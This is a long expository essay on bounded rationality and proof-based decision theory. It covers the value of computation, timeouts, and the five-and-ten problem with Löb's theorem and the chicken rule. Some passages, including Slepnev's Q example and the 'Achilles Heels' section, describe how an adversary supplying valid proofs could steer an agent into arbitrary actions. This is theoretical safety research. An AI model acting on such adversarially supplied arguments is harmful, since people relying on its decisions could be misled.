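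The agent does better to leave its own action off the list of facts to establish, as Slepnev's agent does. It also does better to leave off whatever depends on that action, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Two agents that each wait for the other to decide have the same difficulty.

### What a minute of thought is worth

An agent could answer many questions given enough time, and those answers don't depend on what it decides. Waiting for them can still be a mistake, because deadlines pass and circumstances change. Researchers call reasoning about how to use limited thinking time metareasoning. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, from the late 1980s, derives a formula for the expected value of one more step of search in a game.

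*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the general definition of a computation's value. It is the expected improvement in the decision from carrying out the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose an agent has a decent option, and a minute of thought lowers its utility by 1. There is a 20% chance that the minute turns up an option better by 6. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the minute is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and the agent should think. If the chance is only 10%, the minute is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the agent should act. The break-even chance is one in six. Below that, the agent should act without knowing whether a better option exists, because the expected improvement is smaller than the utility lost by thinking.

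*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) lowers a program's payoff the longer it runs. A program that takes t steps receives its ordinary payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1, and a program that never halts receives zero. Fortnow applies this to chess, with 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², a guaranteed win that takes about 4.6 trillion steps to find is worth no more than resigning on the first move. Perfect play presumably takes far more steps than that, so a player does better to look a few moves ahead, estimate who is winning, and stop when further search would lose more to the discount than it is likely to gain.

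However, the best policy does not always have a fixed cut-off. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If there is a 50% chance that an option better by 6 exists, knowing for certain would be worth 3, so at a cost of 1 per minute the agent should think for at most three minutes on average. A particular run can go on much longer. In one of their examples, action A succeeds half the time, and action B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can run simulations of B for a small fee, and only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. If the fee is low enough, the agent should continue when the two numbers are equal or differ by one. Successes and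 failures could keep alternating, so there is no number of simulations after which the agent is sure to have stopped. The probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length, but any fixed timeout would sometimes stop the agent too early.

Under other assumptions, a fixed limit does no harm. Suppose the agent knows A's success rate, considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for B, and values a success at 1. Hay and colleagues show that if each simulation reduces the payoff by c, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c is 0.01, this is 22, so the agent would never need to exceed a limit of 22.

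### Deciding how long to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation and time. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates a regress that results, using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could simply choose an amount, or could first choose a method for choosing the amount, and before that a method for choosing among methods, and so on. Each level seems to improve on the one below for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

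Some theorists have tried to resolve the regress by defining a limit of the whole sequence of problems and looking for a best option there. Thorstad doubts that people with limited time face anything like this limit problem. According to Thorstad, one analysis also found that a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberation returns the same action whatever the state of the world, in which case deliberating is pointless.

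The usual practical reply is a fixed rule, such as a proof-length limit the designer chose beforehand. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this rule also needs settings, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough and in which order to look at the options, and may well deliberate about that. Thorstad agrees that at some level one must decide without further deliberation, but says that this still needs an argument.

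Another reply is to look only one step ahead and assess each computation as if it were the last. The estimate then takes little computation, but the agent tends to stop too early. Suppose each minute of thought reduces the value of the outcome by 1. One minute can't change the decision, but two minutes have a 50% chance of finding an option better by 6, so thinking for two minutes has an expected net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that looks one step ahead sees only that the first minute loses 1 and achieves nothing, so it never starts. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends more thinking, the best policy does too, so the rule never makes the agent think too long. Russell and Wefald knew that the assumption behind the rule doesn't hold in general, but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way and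 examined significantly more of them.

A designer can also train a policy in advance to decide when to stop. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a learned policy on three problems: when to stop computing, how to divide computing between options, and how to plan. It came close to the best possible performance on all three. In a simulated emergency, it was still useful after they counted the time it took to run. Training moves most of the work to a time when delay does little harm. Someone still has to decide how much training is enough, so the regress remains, but the agent no longer has to deal with it while it is under time pressure.

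None of these replies guarantees a good action. Thorstad thinks we should judge how much an agent thinks separately from what it then does, each by its own consequences, so a sensible amount of thought can still lead to a bad choice. In one of Thorstad's examples, a traveller books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the traveller may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one. Likewise, a proof-searching agent's limit may be right for the problems it usually faces, but the action it takes at the limit may still be wrong.

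### Planning while the world moves

In the worked example, the loss from waiting a minute was known. Often it isn't, because it depends on what happens meanwhile. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep moving while the agent thinks. The agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move. More simulations give better moves but take longer. Earlier work on real-time play fixed the delay, but here the agent chooses it for each decision.

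A small neural network, called the gating policy, chooses a planning time of k frames, from one to four. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame, whatever k is. For the first k − 1 frames, a fast "reflex" policy makes the moves. This policy is the planner's own network used without search, and it takes about two milliseconds. On the last frame, the agent makes the move that the search chose. The search includes the reflex moves in its simulations, so it plans for the position the game will have reached by then. The drawback of planning for longer is that the agent plays more frames on reflex before it makes the move chosen by the search.

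Muppidi and colleagues trained the gating policy by reinforcement learning and left the planner unchanged. The policy's inputs are the game state, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how good the position is. They added no penalty for thinking, so the policy had to learn from the outcomes of games how harmful delay was. They recognise that planning how long to plan could itself keep the agent from acting, but they treat the gating policy's own delay as negligible because running it once takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search.

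They also tested two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the position stays the same while the player plans, but each simulation uses up some of the player's clock. Once the clock runs out, the player follows the reflex policy. The main baselines used a fixed planning budget. For the board games they added hand-made rules, such as always searching as much as possible or doing most of the search in the middle of the game. The table gives average scores, which for the board games are expected results in head-to-head play, averaged over five clock settings.

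| Game | Best fixed budget | Best hand-made rule | Gating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2149 | not tested | 2370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | not tested | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | not tested | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The gain is about 10% in Pac-Man, 11% in Snake and 65% in Tetris. The Tetris result is the most informative because the gating policy never chose three frames, which was the best fixed budget. It reacted at once on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement would do, and planned for two or four frames on crowded ones. A single timeout had to be a compromise between boards that needed different amounts of planning.

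Muppidi and colleagues summarise the pattern as planning deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained, but their Pac-Man results don't fit this well. The policy usually reacted immediately when a ghost was nearby, and planned furthest ahead when the ghosts were far away. The value of computation explains both this and the deeper planning in Tetris, because a crowded board makes a careful move more valuable, while a nearby ghost makes delay more harmful. Danger can therefore be a reason to think for longer or to stop thinking and act.

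The policies also worked without retraining when the game ran on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation, though the slowest of the three processor types missed deadlines at the highest frame rates. The method needs a perfect simulator of the game to work out where the reflex moves will lead, which many agents lack. Muppidi and colleagues also chose the available budgets by hand.

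### Other players who also pay to think

In a game with several players, counting computation against each player's payoff can change which outcomes are stable. Halpern and Pass (2014) model this in *Algorithmic Rationality* with machine games, in which each player chooses a program to play for it. The player's payoff depends both on the programs' actions and on how much computing they use.

One of their games has a single player, who sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000, but the player can decline and take $1. Standard game theory ignores the cost of computing, so it recommends working out the answer however large the number is. If that cost is counted, the player should decline once the calculation costs more than the extra dollar. For any particular number, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just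 prints "not prime" would earn the $2 with very little computation, but the player doesn't know which one is right.

Halpern and Pass show that a game can lose all its Nash equilibria when points are deducted for computation. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Suppose a player gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a loss, and that 1 point is deducted for running a program that always plays the same move and 2 for running one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well on average as any random mixture before the deduction, and its deduction is 1 point smaller. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning and would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium.

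The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps are free. A program that tosses fair coins and has a limit on its running time can't choose each move with probability exactly one third, because each probability it can produce is a whole number divided by a power of two. It can come very close by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and tossing again on the fourth. If it reaches its limit before choosing a move, it plays rock. When both players do this, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The timeout and the default move introduce the small error that prevents an exact equilibrium.

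Equilibria return under some natural conditions, such as free randomisation. Penalties for computation can also create equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, standard theory recommends defecting in every round. In Halpern and Pass's model, using memory reduces a player's payoff. Tit-for-tat needs no memory, since each player sees the other's last move, but a player who wants to cooperate until the final round and then defect has to count the rounds. With their payoffs, the late defection gains 2. If the game lasts 50 rounds and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01, so even a small penalty for memory keeps both players cooperating. However, the model avoids the regress by assuming that players know the penalty for running each program and face no penalty for working out which program is best.

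*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats the choice of what to think about as part of a player's strategy. In its example, two delivery companies each have a routing problem too hard to solve perfectly, and they might save money by pooling their deliveries. Until a deadline, each can use its computing steps to work on its own routes, the other company's routes or the joint plan. Then one company makes a single offer for sharing the gains, and the other accepts or rejects it.

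If the companies know who will make the offer, the other company should work only on its own routes, because a better solution of its own lets it hold out for more. The proposer should work on either the joint plan or its own routes, whichever would leave it with more. Suppose a full session of computing would give it a joint plan worth 10 or a solution of its own worth 5, and the other company's own solution will be worth 4. The proposer would keep 10 − 4 = 6 after an acceptable offer, which is more than 5, so it should spend all its time on the joint plan. If the joint plan would be worth only 8, the proposer would keep 4, so it should work on its own routes. This reasoning assumes that both companies know how fast their solutions will improve. If they don't, the proposer may switch between problems, and may even work on the other company's routes to judge what offer it would accept. When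 neither company knows who will make the offer, some versions of the game have an equilibrium only if the companies randomise what they compute.

Most of this literature treats delay as a burden on the thinker. The value of computation includes the improvement in the decision and the time and effort spent on it, but leaves out how the delay changes what others can know about the agent. Larson and Sandholm's later paper, *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, is a partial exception. It lets the companies make offers while they compute, but in most cases neither does so until the first deadline, because an early offer would reveal what its maker has computed. The strategic benefit of waiting therefore comes from withholding an offer, since the other company can't observe the computing itself. Newcomb's predictor does respond to how the agent reasons, so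 an agent that thinks for longer can become harder to predict and lose the million. A fixed penalty per minute of thought can't represent that loss, because the loss depends on what the predictor works out.

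## Proof-length limits, and proofs that come true because the agent acts on them

The simplest timeout for a proof-searching agent is its proof-length limit, L. A longer limit helps some agents and harms others, depending on what they do with the proofs they find. The usual test is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use to show why an agent has trouble reasoning about itself as one more part of the world. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money:

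```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
```

### What the limit does

Slepnev's 2010 agent collects every theorem of the form "`agent()` = A implies `world()` = U" that has a proof of at most L symbols, and takes the action with the largest U. Each action has an intended proof, which derives the payoff from the code of `world()`, and here both of these proofs are short. If L is too small for either proof, the agent takes its default action.

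A limit that allows only one of the two proofs can be worse than that. Suppose `world()` runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The intended proof that taking 10 pays 10 now has to cover the calculation, while the proof that taking 5 pays 5 is as short as before. If the limit falls between the two lengths, the agent can prove that taking 5 pays 5 but not that taking 10 pays 10, so it takes 5.

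Once L is large enough to allow both intended proofs, the agent takes 10. The intended proofs also rule out spurious ones, as a commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out. A proof that taking 10 pays 0, combined with the intended proof that it pays 10, would refute "`agent()` = 10". As in Newcomb's problem, soundness rules out any such refutation whose length is well below the limit. A spurious proof that barely fits under the limit would do no harm, because the agent chooses the action with the largest payoff it has proved.

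For this agent, then, a longer limit is better if we ignore computing time. Slepnev later complained that the limit is a constant in the agent's code that nobody can derive from the world program alone. No program could calculate a sufficient limit L for every world. Given any program p, we could write a world that runs p and then pays 5 whatever the agent does. If p halts, PA proves for each action that it pays 5, and a sufficient L would reach both proofs. If p never halts, the statement about the action the agent takes is false, so PA cannot prove it. Searching proofs up to length L would therefore settle whether p halts, which no program can do in general. The limit is also part of the agent's code, so raising it can lengthen any proof that has to describe how the agent runs.

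### Stopping at the first proof for each action

Without a limit, the agent needs another rule for when to stop. It could stop once it has one theorem about each action, then take the action with the higher payoff. This rule can lead it to take the lower payoff even though every theorem is true. If the agent proves "taking 10 pays 0" before "taking 10 pays 10", it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. By acting on the proof, the agent makes the premise of "taking 10 pays 0" false, which makes the statement true.

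Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how such a proof can turn up even in so simple a world. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's proposal and which these agents formalise.) The table follows that derivation. An asterisk marks the steps that need the agent to know its search order.

| Step | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent()` = 5 → `world()` = 5 | The code of `world()` |
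| 2 | □(`agent()` = 5 → `world()` = 5) | PA can check the proof in step 1 |
| 3* | The agent finds that proof | Knowledge of the search order |
| 4 | □(`agent()` = 5) → □(`agent()` ≠ 10) | The agent has only one output |
| 5 | □(`agent()` = 5) → □(`agent()` = 10 → `world()` = 0) | A refuted premise implies anything |
| 6* | □(`agent()` = 5) → the agent finds a proof that `agent()` = 10 → `world()` = 0 | Knowledge of the search order |
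| 7 | □(`agent()` = 5) → `agent()` = 5 | The agent compares 5 with 0 |
| 8 | `agent()` = 5 | Löb's theorem, applied to step 7 |

Steps 1 to 7 show, without assuming that the agent takes 5, that it would take 5 if PA proved that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent takes 5. Since PA is sound, the agent does take 5.

The steps with asterisks infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it first. These steps can't always be valid. If they were, the same argument with the two actions swapped would prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would contradict itself. For step 6, the agent has to know that any proof of "taking 10 pays 0" would come before any proof that gives 10 a different payoff.

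Benson-Tilsen's model makes this precise by giving the agent a halting oracle, which it asks about possible payoffs one at a time in a fixed order. Suppose the agent first asks whether PA proves that taking 5 yields 5, and its first question about the other action is whether PA proves that taking 10 yields 0. Every step in the table is then valid, and the agent takes 5. The swapped argument fails because, even if PA proved that the agent takes 10, the agent would still first ask whether PA proves that taking 10 yields 0. To prove that the answer is no, PA would have to prove its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

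Demski and Garrabrant's own example goes wrong even without it. Their agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "taking 5 pays x, and taking 10 pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. Let P be the statement "taking 5 pays 5, and taking 10 pays 0". If P has a proof that the agent has time to find, the agent finds that proof or another with x greater than y, and takes 5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent did not take 10. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P.

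The agent takes 10 if it gives up early, and always takes 5 if it searches for long enough. A full proof of this needs the bounded form of Löb's theorem, because the search time is finite. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly, since only the choice of default treats the two actions differently. If the agent acted on a proof in favour of either action, its choice would depend on the order of its search instead.

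A longer search helps Slepnev's agent but ruins Demski and Garrabrant's. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed to the difference while discussing the prisoner's dilemma. To show that Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes 5, PA only has to show that a certain proof exists. For Slepnev's agent, it would also have to show that no proof gives 10 a higher payoff, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Löb's theorem does not apply to a statement of that kind.

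### Why soundness does not help

PA's soundness rules out only false theorems, and "taking 10 pays 0" is true of an agent that takes 5.

The same problem arises if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. One commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post hoped to grade a source of probabilities by how much probability it gave to false statements, but a source that led the agent to pass up the 10 in this way would get an excellent grade. The usual method of conditioning on each action also fails if the agent is certain that it will not take the 10, because the probability of any payoff given that it takes the 10 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

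More thought or experience may not correct the mistake either. The agent believes that the 10 is worthless, so it never takes it and never learns what it would get by doing so. Demski and Garrabrant call such beliefs spurious counterfactuals. In the proof-based version, the belief is true because the agent avoids the action.

### Treating the world as a function of the action

All of this seems avoidable. The agent could treat the world as a function w(a) of its action, put in 5 and then 10, and compare the results, with no need to prove anything about itself. Readers of Slepnev's posts kept suggesting this. Slepnev replied that one can rewrite a program without inputs as a function of the action in many different ways. Here are three for the five-and-ten problem:

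- w₁(a) returns a.
- w₂(a) ignores a and runs the original code of `world()`.
- w₃(a) returns 10 if a is 10, and a million otherwise.

For an agent that takes 10, all three functions return the same value as `world()` when a is 10. They disagree about taking 5, which pays 5 according to w₁, 10 according to w₂ and a million according to w₃. We can see that w₁ is the right one, but agreement with `world()` doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

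Choosing the right rewriting gets harder when the world contains several programs that behave like the agent. Slepnev's example is a prisoner's dilemma against a slightly altered program that always gives the same output as the agent. A rewriting that replaces only the original copy treats the other player's move as fixed, so the agent defects against its own equivalent. Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem with a separate `predictor()` has the same problem. Choosing correctly requires already knowing which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision, which is what the proofs are meant to establish. Slepnev added that the physical world looks more like a program without inputs that contains many things correlated with us than like a function that takes us as its argument.

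### A searcher that wants one particular proof

In the derivations so far, the agent searches for proofs itself. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) separates finding a proof from checking it. A program called Q supplies a proof, and the agent, A, checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise A works out the problem itself. A gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else.

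In a first attempt, the agent received the proof as an input. This could not work, because the proof would have had to be long enough to contain a statement about an agent reading that same proof. Having Q generate the proof solves the problem, because the proof can then refer to Q by its code.

Q goes through all possible proofs looking for one statement, X:

"If A takes action 1 the payoff is 5, and if A does not take action 1 the payoff is at most 5."

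If X has a proof, Q will find it and give it to the agent, which will check that it is valid and take action 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when 10 was available.

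Q gives the agent only valid proofs, and the agent checks each one anyway. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. In a comment, Nesov attributed the danger to two features of the setup. Q accepts only the spurious argument, whereas an ordinary search would also accept a natural one, and the agent acts on what Q finds. Restricting the search in this way is enough to make the spurious proof exist, so Q does not search forever. Nesov added, half-jokingly, that this was a new level of danger for an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, because people who take its answers seriously could be argued into anything.

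This can happen without anyone designing Q maliciously. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best gets longer, but the spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it doesn't need to cover that branch of the code. If the designer sensibly has the agent look first at the actions likely to have short proofs, the agent may then find the spurious proof first. And if the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof, which would make the fault hard to notice.

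Suppose an agent uses an ordinary search, going through proofs in order of length and acting on the first proof that some action is best. The commenter orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world in which such an agent would always find a chosen spurious proof first. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter, gRR, made several attempts, but gRR and Slepnev found gaps in the arguments. One of gRR's worlds turned out to return 5 for action 1 and 0 for every other action, regardless of the agent, so an agent that took action 1 there made no mistake. In a later discussion under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the guess is that the correct proof probably comes first in simple worlds, and that a spurious proof is more likely to come first as the world gets more complicated. This fits Slepnev's example but is not a theorem.

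Another of Slepnev's commenters, Dmytry, proposed giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. It could then never prove that it will not take an action, so the spurious proofs would fail. Slepnev asked how many independent sources of randomness the world contains. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might run a copy of the agent. If both copies use the same random source, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If they use separate sources, one copy's random actions reveal nothing about the other, and the agent still has to work out by logic how their outputs are connected, which is the rewriting problem again.

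### Are shorter proofs more natural?

In the plain five-and-ten problem, the intended proofs are very short because they derive the payoff directly from the code of `world()` and don't depend on how the agent decides. The spurious proof has to involve the agent's search and an application of Löb's theorem. Nesov thought that shortness captures some of what makes an argument natural, but saw a flaw in using it as a test. If one proof about an action has 1,000 symbols and a conflicting one has 1,010, the shorter one is hardly more natural. A different notation could reverse their order, so the test is meaningful only when the difference in length is large.

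Scott Garrabrant turned this into a conjecture at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worked on these problems. The conjecture is that, for any two statements φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ would really have been true had φ been true. Garrabrant deliberately left this informal, without fixing a proof system or defining "much shorter". There is also no agreed definition of what would really have been true, only clear examples. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the opaque box would be empty if the agent took both boxes, whether or not it actually does. Most participants thought the conjecture must be wrong but failed to find a good counterexample, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

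*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives one, found by Sam Eisenstat:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 ought to pay 10. The agent can't prove this because PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Surprisingly, PA does prove that action 1 pays 0, by the following argument.

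1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. From the code of `world()`, PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can also verify the agent's run, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1.

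So "action 1 pays 0" has a proof and "action 1 pays 10" has none, which is the largest possible gap. According to the conjecture, if the agent had taken action 1, PA would have been inconsistent.

One participant in the discussion half-defended this answer, suggesting that perhaps the agent can consistently reason that freely choosing this action would make arithmetic inconsistent, but mostly didn't believe it. The post points instead to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the successful search that must have caused it. That is valid logic, but it isn't how we consider alternatives. When we ask what would happen if someone pressed a switch, we follow the effects of pressing it and hold the causes fixed. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an action and its causes, but nobody had a good equivalent for logical facts.

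The conjecture still fails when proof length is limited. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the wrong proof still works and stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. The right conclusion, that action 1 pays 10, cannot have a proof within the limit, because the agent would find it and take action 1, and the payoff would then have to be both 10 and 0. PA does prove this conclusion beyond the limit, but that proof works by simulating the agent and showing that it takes action 2, so it is just as vacuous as the short one.

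*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the idea by adding the supposition to the axioms, together with any background facts we want to keep, even if the result is inconsistent. It then gives a statement a value near 1 if its proof from these axioms is much shorter than the proof of its negation. In Eisenstat's example, the axioms would include "PA is consistent" and "`agent()` = 1". Reading the code of `world()` now gives a short proof that the payoff is 10, while the proof that it is 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem and is longer. "The payoff is 10" therefore correctly gets a value near 1. The post made no claims about how an agent would behave if it used these values to make its own decisions.

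Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, and said there was nothing deep about it, since it's easy to write statements that are hard to evaluate. Eisenstat was also pessimistic about putting logical facts in any objective order in time, because it seemed absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Proof length does put such facts in an order, but that order depends on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with any decision. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later attempt to build counterfactuals from proof lengths, has a similar problem, since the value of a set of possibilities depends on how one writes the set down.

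### Lower bounds that never reach 100

The intended proofs have so far given exact payoffs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* considers real-number payoffs, for which such proofs may be impossible. Even with a halting oracle, an agent cannot always decide whether two real numbers are equal, so it may be unable to compare its options. In the post, the agent instead proves lower bounds of the form "taking action a yields at least u", where u is a fraction. After a set time, it takes the action with the highest proven bound. Soundness again guarantees that it receives at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, given enough time, the agent proves that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000 and takes one box.

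A commenter objected that if the best payoff is an irrational number, there is no highest fraction below it, so the agent might reach the time limit before its bounds are good enough. The author answered that there is always a fraction between two different numbers. If one action yields π and the other yields 3.1, the agent only has to prove that the first yields at least 3.14.

The commenter preferred to bound each payoff from above as well as below, and to act once the ranges no longer overlapped. This would remove the fixed limit but allow spurious proofs again. If the agent quickly proved that it would not one-box, it could conclude that one-boxing pays exactly 0 and two-boxing exactly 1,000, and take both boxes. The commenter replied that the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it will not take, would prevent this.

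A commenter, crediting Zeno, objected that a timeout of any length could fail. The agent's reasoning might produce an endless series of lower bounds for action 1, such as 99, 99.9 and 99.99, which approach 100 without reaching it. If action 2 yields exactly 100, the agent will reject action 1 however long it waits, even if action 1 really yields far more. The author replied that the agent should enumerate every proof of a lower bound, without skipping any. If the formal system proves that action 1 yields at least 101, that proof has a finite length, so a long enough search will reach it, however many weaker bounds come first. The commenter withdrew the objection, agreeing that enumerating every proof avoids the problem.

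That reply covers only bounds that the formal system can prove. Suppose action 2 pays exactly 100, and action 1 pays 101 if PA is consistent and 100 − 1/n if it is not, where n is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction. (The world program needs a halting oracle to compute this.) For every k, PA proves that no contradiction has a proof shorter than k symbols, so it proves that action 1 pays at least 100 − 1/k. To take action 1, the agent would need a proof that it pays at least 100. But then PA could verify the agent's run, conclude that the payoff is at least 100, and so prove its own consistency, which is impossible. The agent therefore takes action 2 once it has proved what that action pays, however long it searches, and gets 100 instead of 101.

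## Rules for screening the proofs an agent acts on

A proof about what an agent will do can mislead the agent only if the agent acts in accordance with it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the simplest case, an agent that takes the 5 whenever it finds a proof that it will. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, just as it does for Slepnev's program that searches for a proof that it returns 1, so the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. An adversary could substitute any other action for the 5, and the result is the same whether the adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it unaided. To be safe, an agent must be willing to act against a proof about what it will do. The cleanest way to build this in requires a halting oracle, and other versions use a limit on proof length instead.

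### The chicken rule with a halting oracle

In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent can use an oracle to check whether PA proves any given statement.

1. For each action a, check whether PA proves `agent()` ≠ a. If it does, return a at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "`agent()` = a implies `world()` = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
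3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked it out earlier that year for agents without oracles, stating it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The rule never applies if PA is sound, though it looks perverse because it makes the agent take an action without considering the payoff. If PA refuted some action, meaning it proved that the agent will not take it, the oracle would report this, and the agent would take a refuted action in step 1. PA would then have proved something false, which a sound system never does. So a sound PA refutes no action, and the agent always reaches step 2.

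This protects step 2 from spurious proofs. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the code of `world()` that one-boxing yields 1,000,000. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields 42. Since `world()` can't return both numbers, PA could then prove that the agent does not one-box. But the chicken rule ensures that PA refutes no action, so each action has exactly one provable utility, and the agent takes one box. The rule also blocks the derivation that led an agent to take the 5 over the 10. That derivation needed the step "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5". Under the chicken rule this step fails, because a proof that the agent takes the 5 would refute taking the 10, and the agent would then take the 10.

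When a deterministic agent has no oracle, a record of its run is a proof in PA of what it returns. Here the record includes the oracle's answers, such as "PA does not refute action 1". An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that PA fails to prove even one statement would prove PA consistent, which PA can't do. PA therefore can't prove which action the agent will choose, but it can still prove what each action leads to. In the discussion under *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012), Nesov suggested that controlling an event may mean that nobody can predict it outright, but one can predict it given the agent's action.

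The argument needs PA to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that triggering the rule would make the formal system inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". An argument in the comments shows why the difference matters. Suppose the agent has two actions and uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because PA cannot disprove the axiom. But it proves its own inconsistency, and therefore proves that it refutes every action. It then proves that the chicken rule will make the agent take whichever action it checks first, which refutes the second. The oracle finds a refutation of only the second action, so the agent takes that action whatever the payoffs are. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that checks one-boxing first takes both boxes.

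Since PA refutes no action, adding "`agent()` = a" to its axioms gives a consistent theory for every a. One commenter at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, because it gives a coherent picture of what follows from each action, including those the agent won't take. The commenter then found the construction less interesting. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program too complicated for PA to understand would give much the same result, but that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, which the proofs were supposed to do.

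The guarantee also applies only where PA proves a utility for every action. This condition often fails when the world contains another agent with different code, and Slepnev did not claim to have a good solution for such cases.

### Guarding up to a known length

A program without an oracle can't rule out every refutation of its actions, since a record of its own run proves that it doesn't take the others. Nesov observes that the program only has to avoid predicting its decision before making it. Suppose the designer knows that the intended proofs have length at most L. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will have found them all once it has checked every proof of length L. It can then apply the chicken rule, looking for refutations of its actions up to some guard length greater than L and taking any action it finds refuted.

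Let L be 1,000 symbols in Newcomb's problem, and suppose there were a spurious proof, also of at most 1,000 symbols, that one-boxing yields 0. The intended proof and the spurious one together take up at most 2,000 symbols. Another 50 symbols, say, are enough to add that `world()` can't return both 1,000,000 and 0 and to conclude that the agent does not one-box. This refutation has at most 2,050 symbols, so if the guard length is 2,100, the agent would find it and one-box, and PA would have proved something false. Therefore there is no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer, and the agent acts on the intended ones.

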